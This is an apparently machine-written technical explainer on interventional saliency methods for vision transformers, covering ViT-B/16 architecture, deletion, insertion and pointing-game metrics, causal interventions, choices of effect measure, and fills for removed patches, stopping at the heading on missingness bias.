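# Interventional saliency methods for explaining vision transformer predictions

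## Vision transformers, saliency maps and how maps are scored

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small square patches, turning each patch into a vector, and passing information between the vectors through a stack of layers. A saliency map is a picture that gives each patch or pixel a score for its importance to one prediction. Interventional saliency methods make these maps by altering something in the model's computation, running the model again, and recording how much the predicted probability changes. People use the maps to see how a model behaves, and especially to catch a classifier that relies on something incidental, such as the background.

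### From image to probability

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-B/16 model ("B" for the Base size, 16 for the width of a patch in pixels) is now often used to test explanation methods, so this section follows one image through it.

The model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned matrix **E** maps them to a vector of length 768. (The two lengths match by coincidence; the Large model uses vectors of length 1,024.) The vector that represents a patch as it passes through the model is called a token.

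Nothing in a token so far records where its patch came from. The model therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs from slot to slot. It also puts one extra token at the front of the sequence, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which starts out the same for every image and belongs to no patch. The input to the first layer is then a list of 197 vectors:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

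Twelve blocks follow, each with two steps. In the attention step the tokens exchange information. In the second step a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately, widening it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and narrowing it again. Both steps add their output to what was already there:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

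MSA is multi-head self-attention, and LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token before the step. The additions are the residual connections, also called skip connections. A token's value at a given layer is its hidden state.

After the twelfth block the model reads the class from the CLS token alone. A final linear layer turns it into one number per class, the logit: 1,000 of them for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The softmax function turns the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

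$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Since every class's logit appears in the softmax denominator, a class's probability can change while its own logit stays the same. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.67. If the second logit falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.79, though its logit is still 2. An explanation of a prediction therefore has to specify which number it explains. Most of the methods below use the probability or the logit of one class, the target class. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which tests its method on a ViT-B/16 with a photograph of a dog and a cat, uses a difference between logits instead.

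### The attention step

Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads. Inside one head, three learned matrices turn each token $i$ into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In ViT-B/16 each has 64 numbers. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, gloss the query as a question, the key as a measure of the token's relevance to it, and the value as the information sent in reply. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, applies a softmax, and takes a weighted sum of the values:

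$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The quantity inside the exponential is the attention score, and the softmax output $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weights for one token are positive and sum to 1, so more weight on one patch means less on the others.

ViT-B/16 has 12 heads in each block, each with its own matrices. The block joins the 12 outputs end to end, which restores the length of 768, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. With 12 blocks of 12 heads, the model computes 144 tables of attention weights per image, each 197 by 197. The CLS token's row in any of these tables can be reshaped into a 14 by 14 picture once the entry for CLS itself is removed.

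### Location and mixing in late layers

Saliency methods that work inside the model depend on a correspondence between tokens and places in the image. The residual connections explain why there is one at all. Unroll the two update equations and the hidden state of patch $i$ after the last block is its starting vector plus everything the blocks have added:

$$z_{12}^i = z_0^i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \left(a_\ell^i + m_\ell^i\right)$$

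Here $a$ stands for the attention outputs and $m$ for the MLP outputs. The patch's own content and position remain in the sum throughout. Information from other patches enters only through attention, but it can enter early. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, and the average attention distance grows with depth. Halfway through a 12-layer model, the token for the patch at row 3, column 5 still occupies that patch's place in the sequence, but six attention layers may have added information from the rest of the image.

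Researchers disagree about how much location information tokens keep by the end of the network. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared tokens from the final block with patches of the input, using a statistical measure of similarity between two sets of vectors. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. Skip connections explain much of this match between token and location. In the second half of the network, a patch token's hidden state comes mostly from the skip connection, and each step adds comparatively little. But the match was much weaker in a model the team trained without a CLS token, which averages all its tokens at the end.

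Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree about every block except the last. They took the final linear layer of a ViT-B/16, which was trained on the CLS token, and applied it unchanged to individual patch tokens. It still classified 75.75% of ImageNet validation images correctly on average, against 84.20% for the model used normally. If a patch token from a corner of the image can be used to classify it nearly as well as the CLS token can, the last block must have spread class information to all the patch tokens. In a second experiment, they introduced the CLS token only at the twelfth and last block. Accuracy fell only to 78.61%, so the CLS token can evidently gather most of the information it needs in that one block.

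Part of this conflict is only apparent, because a token can resemble its own patch and also carry the class of the whole image. The rest is real, since Raghu and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on individual patch tokens did poorly in models with a CLS token. The two groups used different models and classifiers, which may explain the disagreement. For saliency, the cautious reading is that a token from the middle of the network is a fair stand-in for a place in the image, but a token from the very end may not be. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this reading, based on how much more a patch attends to patches of the same object than to the rest of the image. In CLIP-L/14, a larger transformer, this gap widened through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then shrank as attention to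 the background grew.

### What a saliency map is

The model's score for target class $y$ on image $x$ is $f(x)_y$. A saliency map is a list of numbers $A(p_1), \dots, A(p_N)$, one per patch, where a higher number means a greater contribution to $f(x)_y$. For ViT-B/16, these numbers form a 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the image and draws as a heat map. Some methods score pixels instead. To compare the two kinds of map, *Matryoshka attribution* sums the pixel scores within each patch.

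A saliency map is a claim about one model, one image and one class, so the map should change when the class does. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of several sheep in which a classifier also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. The maps located the mistake but could not establish what about the black sheep misled the classifier, because a saliency map shows only which parts of an image matter to the prediction. Petsiuk et al. suggest that black sheep were rare in the classifier's training data.

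It also leaves "importance" undefined, and the three main families of methods define it differently. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the target-class score responds to very small changes in the input or the hidden states. Attention methods treat patches that receive a lot of attention weight as important. Intervention methods set part of the computation to a chosen value, let everything downstream run as usual, and measure how the score changes. These families overlap, and several well-known methods multiply attention weights by gradients.

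### Deletion and insertion

Different methods give different maps for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to score them. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that need no human labels.

The deletion metric sets pixels to zero in batches, from the highest score on the map to the lowest, until the whole image is black. The model runs after each batch, and the deletion curve plots the probability of the target class against the fraction of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the deletion AUC. If the map gives its highest scores to the pixels the model uses, the probability drops early and the area is small, so lower is better.

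The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order as deletion, from highest saliency to lowest. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a higher insertion AUC is better. Insertion uses a blurred background because sharp-edged pieces on a flat one can look like an object. Deletion uses a flat background because blurring a small region hardly removes it, since a good classifier can infer the missing detail. Many papers also report insertion AUC minus deletion AUC as a single score.

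In an invented example, an image has four patches, which show a dog's head, its body, grass and sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.80. Map A ranks the patches head, body, grass, sky. Map B ranks them grass, head, body, sky.

| Patches changed | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
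| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Area (AUC)** | **0.25** | **0.35** | **0.60** | **0.45** |

Each area is measured under straight lines joining the points, with each patch taking up a quarter of the width. Map A does better on both tests, and its difference is 0.35, compared with 0.10 for map B. The scores depend only on how a map orders the patches, so map A would score the same whether it gave the head 100 times the value of the body or barely more.

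Deletion and insertion scores can rank real maps differently, because one test removes pixels from a complete image and the other adds them to an empty one. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports both scores for several maps of the same ViT-B/16 predictions. For a picture of a vine snake, one map built from attention weights and gradients had a deletion AUC of 0.114 and an insertion AUC of 0.337. A map from a closely related method scored 0.122 and 0.544. The first map is slightly better at deletion and far worse at insertion. Both tests also run the model on damaged images unlike its training data, which limits how much we can rely on the scores.

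### The pointing game, and two meanings of a good map

The other common test relies on human annotations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) called it the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It counts a hit if the highest point on the map falls on an object of the target class, as marked by human annotators, and a miss otherwise. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. Zhang and colleagues averaged it over object categories, while Izadi and colleagues take the share over all images. The original version also counted points within 15 pixels of the object as hits, so as not to penalise coarse maps.

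A raw score needs a baseline for comparison because photographers tend to put their subjects in the middle. On the two datasets Zhang and colleagues used, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% (PASCAL VOC 2007) and 27.7% (COCO, which has more crowded scenes).

In the four-patch example, map A is a hit in the pointing game and map B is a miss, which agrees with the deletion and insertion results. But suppose a second classifier recognises dogs mainly by the lawn they stand on. Removing the grass first might lower its probability from 0.80 to 0.30, 0.10 and then zero, giving map B a deletion AUC of 0.20. Removing the head and body first might lower it only to 0.70 and 0.50 before the grass is removed, giving map A a deletion AUC of 0.40. Map B explains this classifier better than map A does, but it is still a miss in the pointing game.

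Deletion and insertion try to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model uses, while localization tests measure how well the map agrees with a person's outline of the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road is part of the reason the model predicts "car", a map that includes the road is correct, but it will get a lower score when compared with the car's outline. Vision transformers may well use the background in this way. Ghiasi and colleagues blanked out the objects in ImageNet pictures and found that transformers consistently classified the images from the background alone better than convolutional networks, the older standard design.

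Localization scores remain popular because they rely on object outlines, which are plentiful, whereas ground truth about explanations that does not come from people is rarely available outside synthetic images (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?*). If a model relies on the object, a map that misses it is probably bad, but the model may rely on something else. On DeiT3-L/16, one of the transformers Izadi and colleagues tested, a gradient method called Libra IxG+ had the best insertion-minus-deletion score of all 11 methods, 35.8 points, but hit the object in only 39% of images. Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, scored 30.4 points and hit the object in 70%. These scores cannot settle whether Libra IxG+ was pointing at the wrong place or at something outside the outline that the model uses.

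## Interventions and the change in predicted probability

A trained network is a causal model because it is a fixed set of equations that compute each value from earlier ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a function that sets the variable's value from the values of other variables. In a vision transformer, the variables are the pixels, hidden states, attention scores and logits, and the mechanisms are the update equations given above. Anyone with the network's weights can read these mechanisms directly, whereas people who study the weather or the brain have to infer them from data.

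### Overwriting a value

An intervention on a variable $h$, written $do(h = v)$, replaces its mechanism with a constant $v$. The model then recomputes everything downstream of $h$, and all other values stay as they were.

A network with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ computes $a = x_1 + x_2$, $b = 2x_1$ and $y = a + b$. In the clean run, $a = 4$, $b = 2$ and $y = 6$. Under $do(a = 0)$, the output is 2. The inputs keep their values even though they no longer add up to $a$, and $b$ is still 2 because it does not depend on $a$. Under $do(x_1 = 0)$, both branches change, giving $a = 3$, $b = 0$ and $y = 3$.

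For a vision transformer, the effect is the probability of the target class $c$ in the clean run, with nothing overwritten, minus its probability in the intervened run:

$$\Delta = p_c(x) - p_c(x;\, do(h = v))$$

Overwriting a patch in one photograph changes only that patch, so the resulting change in the "dog" probability measures the patch's effect. Comparing photographs in which the patch happens to be green with other photographs mixes that effect with the effects of everything that tends to accompany a green patch. For example, green patches come with lawns, and lawns often come with dogs. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, place association and intervention on separate levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, in which data about associations cannot in general answer questions about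 interventions.

Geiger and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which replace a mechanism with a constant, from soft interventions, which replace it with a different function, so the new value can still depend on the image. Halving an attention score is a soft intervention. The distinction hardly matters for a single image if nothing earlier in the computation has changed, because halving a score of 4 then has the same effect as setting it to 2.

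Experiments on a network can be useful even when its equations are known. Geiger and colleagues concede that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, but a list of weights and activations gives a person no understanding. Their theory tests whether a simple, readable algorithm matches the network when both undergo corresponding interventions. A saliency map is less ambitious because it doesn't propose an algorithm. It condenses a huge number of causal facts into 196 scores, and methods differ in how they do this.

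### Effects on the model and effects in the world

$\Delta$ measures an effect on the model's output. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) warns that people easily confuse the causal structure of a model with that of the thing it models. If blanking out the grass lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.30, then the grass helped cause this model's prediction. This doesn't show whether grass has anything to do with dogs, or whether another classifier would react the same way.

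Interventions on pixels also ignore how the parts of a scene depend on each other. Removing a real dog from a lawn also removes its shadow, but blanking out the dog's patches leaves the shadow. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that neighbouring pixels do not cause each other, though they may have a common source in the scene. A person could therefore paint over one part of a picture without changing the rest.

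Penzel and Denzler change properties of the scene instead. They trained one cat-and-dog classifier on dark cats and light dogs, another on the reverse, and a third on unbiased data. They then used an image-editing model to darken the fur of a light-coloured dog step by step. Both biased classifiers switched their predictions as the fur changed colour, while the unbiased one did not. A patch-based map could highlight the dog for all three classifiers without showing that colour was the reason for two of the predictions.

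### Single images, averages and significance tests

Chattopadhyay and colleagues were among the first to treat attribution explicitly as a causal problem. They define the individual causal effect of setting input $x_i$ to $\alpha$, for one input vector $u$, as

$$\text{ICE} = y_{x_i=\alpha}(u) - y(u)$$

Perturbation and gradient methods are both special cases of this interventional approach. Perturbation methods make a large change, such as replacing a patch with black. If $\alpha$ is instead the original value plus a tiny $\epsilon$, dividing the effect by $\epsilon$ gives the partial derivative. The effect has the opposite sign to $\Delta$ above because here the clean output is subtracted.

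One interventional method uses an average causal effect, which is the expected output under $do(x_i = \alpha)$, taken over the other inputs, minus a baseline. This average describes how the network treats an input in general. A saliency map explains one prediction, so it needs the individual effect for that image, or an average over altered versions of the image.

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues intervene on the weights. For each neuron, they multiply selected outgoing weights by a factor $\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ cuts the connections and $\beta = 1$ leaves them unchanged. They record the change in the output before the softmax for many images of one class, then use a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level to determine which neurons have an effect. Working backwards from the class output, layer by layer, they build a graph of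 the important neurons.

Masking fewer than 20% of the top-ranked neurons sharply reduced the accuracy of four ImageNet models on the class in question. To check stability, the team ran 1,000 experiments with $\beta$ between about 0.01 and 0.5, and 98% to 100% of the neurons reappeared in each. This is a fairly lenient test because all the interventions weaken the same weights in the same direction. All the models were convolutional networks, and the team left transformers to future work.

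The t-test is used here only to check whether an effect holds on average across images. There is no measurement noise to rule out, because a network in normal use is deterministic and gives the same result each time it is run on the same image. A statistically significant effect can also be very small. In Penzel and Denzler's experiment, changing the background brightness had a significant effect on the classifier trained on dark cats, at the 0.01 level, but the average change in its output was only 0.00006 per editing step.

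### What fixes an intervention

Two methods can both "remove a patch" and still do different things. Anyone designing an intervention has to settle four matters:

- Site: the pixels, a token before the first block, a hidden state at some later layer, an attention score, a whole attention head, or a weight.
- Replacement value: what goes in place of the old value, such as black, a blur or an average, or nothing at all if the model can simply run without the token.
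- Size: one part at a time, or a group. In a transformer trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) overwrites all the hidden states belonging to one object together.
- Starting point: a full image from which something is taken away, or a blank one to which something is added.

The effect of an intervention depends on where it is applied, because attention copies information between tokens. Blanking out a patch's pixels removes its content before the model processes it. Overwriting the patch's hidden state after block 6 leaves intact whatever the first six attention steps have already copied to other tokens, so the effect can be small even if the patch is essential. A large effect is also ambiguous, because the overwritten state may contain information from other patches.

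A related problem affects any method that intervenes on a hidden state and draws the result at that token's place in the image. Reading such a map as showing the patch's effect means assuming that if the patch affects the hidden state, and the hidden state affects the prediction, then the patch affects the prediction. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to show that this inference can fail. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder.

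Mueller expects such chains to break often in neural networks, because one neuron can influence another through many routes. They are more likely to hold where all the information has to pass through one bottleneck, such as the complete set of hidden states at the end of a layer. A single token is not such a bottleneck, so even a map based on middle-layer tokens depends on the assumption that the chain holds.

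No method can test every possible set of visible patches. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches, so there are 196 ways to remove one, 19,110 ways to remove two, and $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$, possible sets in total.

### Removal, insertion and redundancy

The choice of starting point can reverse the result. Let $v(S)$ be the target-class probability when only the patches in set $S$ are visible, and let $N$ be the full set. Patch $i$ then has a removal effect and an insertion effect:

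$$\text{removal}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{insertion}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Suppose only two patches affect the prediction, each showing one ear of a cat. One model predicts "cat" if either ear is visible, a second does so only if both are visible, and in a third each ear contributes separately to the prediction.

| | Either is enough | Both are required | Each adds its share |
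|---|---|---|---|
| Neither visible | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One visible | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Both visible | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Removal effect of one ear** | **0.00** | **0.90** | **0.45** |
| **Insertion effect of one ear** | **0.90** | **0.00** | **0.45** |

Removing one patch at a time would produce a completely blank map for the first model, even though it uses only the ears. Inserting one patch at a time would produce a blank map for the second. Both results are valid, because removal measures whether a patch is necessary given the rest of the image, while insertion measures whether it is sufficient by itself.

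Averaging the removal and insertion effects gives each ear a score of 0.45 in all three models. This avoids the blank maps but gives the same result for models that work differently. Removing both ears at once has an effect of 0.90 in every case, which shows that the pair matters but not how the ears work together. Distinguishing the three models requires keeping the two effects separate.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the same asymmetry for experiments that copy hidden states from one run into another. Copying clean values into a corrupted run works like insertion and finds parts that can each restore the clean run's prediction alone. Copying corrupted values into a clean run works like removal and finds parts that the model needs in combination. They stress that the two directions are not symmetric, a point they consider underrated.

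The first column of the table shows what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. Mueller argues that intervening on one part at a time will systematically miss such causes. Testing more images will not help, because every image with two clear ears gives the same zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) makes the corresponding point about attention heads. If two heads perform the same function, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot, so their importance has to be measured jointly.

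### How redundant real predictions are

Real image classifiers have a good deal of this redundancy. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into a 7 by 7 grid and blurred all but a chosen set of cells. They searched for minimal sufficient sets, which keep at least 90% of the full-image probability but fall below that level if any cell is removed.

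For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, the search found an average of 8.95 such sets per image, each with about 7.7 of the 49 cells. There may be more, since the search did not cover every combination. The cells within a set resemble the "both are required" column, because losing any one of them takes the probability below the threshold. Separate sets are closer to "either is enough", because one may still be complete when another is broken. But the sets can overlap, and if an image had nine sets that all included the animal's head, the head would not be redundant.

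The same study found that transformers often fall between the two extremes. Jiang and colleagues counted the smaller subsets that still kept at least half of the original probability. DeiT-S had about 2,400 per image, compared with about 300 for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. Removing cells from the image tends to lower a transformer's confidence gradually. A version of DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network had only about 470 of these subsets, and its sufficient sets were smaller and more numerous, so these differences depend on training as well as architecture.

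A small removal effect is weak evidence that a patch in a saliency map is irrelevant. A patch of ViT-B/16 covers about half a percent of the image, and its neighbours usually show more of the same object. The network can also compensate internally. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that disabling an attention head could change its own layer's output considerably but barely change the final probabilities, possibly because later heads make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on language models in which backup parts replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% may be enough to detect, but it understates the original part's contribution.

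### Choosing a measure of the effect

So far the effect has been a difference between two probabilities. That is easy to understand, but the softmax makes it uneven. If an intervention changes each class's logit by a small amount $\delta_k$, the probability of the target class $c$ changes by approximately

$$p_c\left(\delta_c - \sum_k p_k \delta_k\right)$$

If only the target logit changes, this reduces to $p_c(1 - p_c)\,\delta_c$. The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is largest when the probability is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Near those extremes, a large change in the logit hardly changes the probability, which is called saturation.

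Several other measures are in use. The logit difference is the target logit minus that of a chosen rival. The log-odds, $\log(p_c/(1-p_c))$, compare the target class with all the others together. The change in cross-entropy is $\log(p_c^{\text{clean}} / p_c^{\text{int}})$, where "int" marks the intervened run. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole list of class probabilities before and after, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M$:

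$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{M_k}$$

The next table applies them to four interventions on a three-class classifier. The first class is the target, the second is the rival, and all logarithms are natural.

| | Confident model, target falls | Less certain model, target falls | Only the rival rises | All logits fall |
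|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | (10, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Logits after | (7, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (3, 5, 0) | (0, −1, −3) |
| Target probability before | 0.9996 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Target probability after | 0.9924 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.705 |
| **Fall in probability** | 0.007 | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0 |
| **Fall in target logit** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Fall in logit difference** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
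| **Fall in log-odds** | 3 | 3 | 2.88 | 0 |
| **Rise in cross-entropy** | 0.007 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 0 |
| **Jensen-Shannon divergence** | 0.002 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0 |

In the first two columns, the target logit falls by the same amount, but the probability falls more than 80 times as much in the second. Cross-entropy does not solve this, because $-\log p$ is almost the same as $1 - p$ when $p$ is close to 1. When $p$ is close to 0, a fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001 raises cross-entropy by 4.6, even though the probability has hardly changed. The logit difference and the log-odds give the same result for both models.

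The last column shows the weakness of using the raw target logit. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. A patch can therefore raise or lower the target logit without affecting the choice between classes.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each part of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream (the running sum that the residual connections carry forward), and the logits depend linearly on that sum, apart from layer normalization. A part can therefore easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it cannot directly add 20 percentage points to a probability. In their example, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

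The logit difference requires choosing a rival class, and ImageNet offers 999 candidates. It can also be misleading, because the wrong class usually has a high logit in a corrupted run. An intervention that merely damages the model may lower that logit, which raises the difference and makes it look as if the intervention has restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits and computing several measures, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

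### When the measure changes the map

The simplest methods remove one patch at a time from a single image. For these maps, probability, log-odds and cross-entropy all rank the patches in the same order, because the patch whose removal leaves the lowest probability also causes the largest fall in log-odds and the largest rise in cross-entropy. The choice among these measures therefore changes the map's colours but not its deletion and insertion scores, which depend only on the ranking.

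The choice between measuring changes in probability and in log-odds starts to matter when a method averages over many partly masked versions of an image. Suppose the model gives the target class a probability of 0.70 in one masked version and 0.999 in another. Hiding patch A as well lowers the first probability to 0.50 and does not change the second. Hiding patch B instead lowers the second to 0.95 and does not change the first. On average, hiding patch A lowers the probability more (0.10 against about 0.02), but hiding patch B lowers the log-odds more (1.98 against 0.42).

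*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to text-based decision models, whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. KernelSHAP runs the model on many masked inputs and fits a score for each part of the input, assuming that the scores add up. When probabilities are near 1, the fitted scores become compressed. Fitting them to the log-odds instead undoes the compression and needs no extra runs, because the log-odds are calculated from the same probabilities. The log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the method cuts probabilities off just short of both. Moving the cut-off between 0.00001 and 0.001 did not change the word rankings.

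Some evidence from gradient methods favors using the probability. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared maps computed from the class probability and from the raw class logit, using three datasets and three classifiers. The logit maps had a worse insertion-minus-deletion score in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. This does not count against log-odds or logit differences, because they account for the rival classes and a raw logit does not. Deletion and insertion curves also normally plot the probability, which gives an advantage to maps computed from it.

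Sometimes raw scores are hard to compare for a simpler reason: the amount that could be gained or lost differs from image to image. *Where To Look?* (2026) therefore divides by the whole gap between the clean run and a run on a noisy version of the image:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{patch}}$ is the score after restoring one clean hidden state in the noisy run. If the clean score is 0.30, the noisy score 0.20 and the restored score 0.28, restoring that hidden state recovers 80% of the gap. The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable if the noise hardly changed the score.

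### Rival classes and the kite that looked like an eagle

In the third column of the effect table, the increase in the rival class's score alone lowers the target's probability from 0.705 to 0.118. A probability-based map would mark the removed patch as strong evidence for the target, even though the patch only kept the rival's score down. That effect can be a legitimate part of the explanation. For instance, stripes may matter to "zebra" mainly because they rule out "horse".

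*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, by Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, shows the opposite case. Its method runs the model on many subsets of an image's tokens. For an ImageNet photograph of a bird labeled "kite", the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" only 0.0004. The map for "bald eagle" clearly highlighted the bird, but the map for "kite" highlighted the background.

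The softmax can explain this. The two probabilities imply that the eagle's logit was about 7.8 higher than the kite's. Suppose the logits were 11.8 for eagle and 4 for kite with the bird visible, and 3 and 1 with it hidden. The bird then raised the kite's logit by 3 but the eagle's by 8.8, so hiding it improves the kite's odds against the eagle from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 7. The views without the bird therefore give "kite" its highest probability.

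Englebert and colleagues found that removing the softmax made the "kite" map highlight the bird, but the maps became less specific to a class. With raw logits, anything that makes the image look like a bird of prey counts in favour of both species, whereas with probabilities a patch counts only if it favours one class over its competitors. Logit maps are therefore needed to show where the model found any evidence for a kite, and probability maps to show why it did not choose "kite".

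Englebert and colleagues saw the same behaviour in several images, and it was stronger when the model disagreed more with the label. They take it as proof that their method is strongly class-specific. The softmax probably causes much of it. If so, other methods that weight masked images by probability should show it too. The behaviour also means that a benchmark will penalise such maps for an accurate result if it uses maps for the labelled class even when the model predicts another class.

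The same choice arises with gradient methods. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a proposal to calculate gradients from the softmax output instead of the logits, and extended it to vision transformers. The resulting maps were contrastive, showing why the model preferred one class to the others. The formula for small changes above explains this contrast, since it subtracts the probability-weighted average change in all the logits from the change in the target logit.

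### Effects without a target class

Some measures do not use a target class. When Li and colleagues disabled attention heads, they recorded both the change in the true class's probability and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence captures changes that the true class's probability can miss, such as shifts in probability among the wrong classes. But it is never negative, so its sign cannot distinguish a head that supports the correct answer from one that works against it. It also saturates, as the table shows.

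The same approach extends to models that do not classify, such as those that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blurred random regions of the image and measured the squared distance between the model's predicted actions before and after. If the model's actions follow a normal distribution with fixed, equal spread in every direction, this distance is proportional to the KL divergence between the two action distributions. Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it measures how much a region changes the prediction, but not whether the change is for better or worse.

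## What replaces a removed patch

Unlike a word in a sentence, a pixel cannot be deleted from an image, because every position in the grid must hold some colour. A method that "removes" a patch at the pixel level therefore replaces it with another patch, so the measured effect combines the loss of the old content with the model's response to the new.

### Why pixels have no value for "absent"

A removed patch is usually filled with black, an average colour, a blurred copy of the region, or noise. Black is the most popular, and *LibraGrad* (2024) lists three objections to it. Painting a dark patch black removes very little, so a black drawing on a white background survives almost unchanged. Black squares are rare in photographs and may disrupt the model. The patch also keeps its token, which the model can still use for calculations that have little to do with the patch.

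Two papers that both report "zeroed" patches may have shown their models different images, because a zero pixel is black before normalisation but usually grey after it. Most image pipelines normalise an image before it reaches the model by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With the usual ImageNet settings, a dull grey becomes zero and black becomes roughly −2. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) avoids black for this reason and fills a patch with the image's own average colour. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) sets patches to zero after normalisation, which gives them the mean colour of the training data.

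A more realistic fill can hide the effect of removing a patch. If a generative model fills a gap in the middle of a dog, it will probably use the neighbouring patches to paint more dog, so the removal effect will be small. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) compared fills while training a network to draw saliency maps for a fixed ResNet-50. The error in locating the object was 36.1% with no infilling, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two learned infilling networks. These figures measure agreement with human-drawn boxes, not faithfulness, but they show no benefit from the more elaborate fills.

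### Missingness bias

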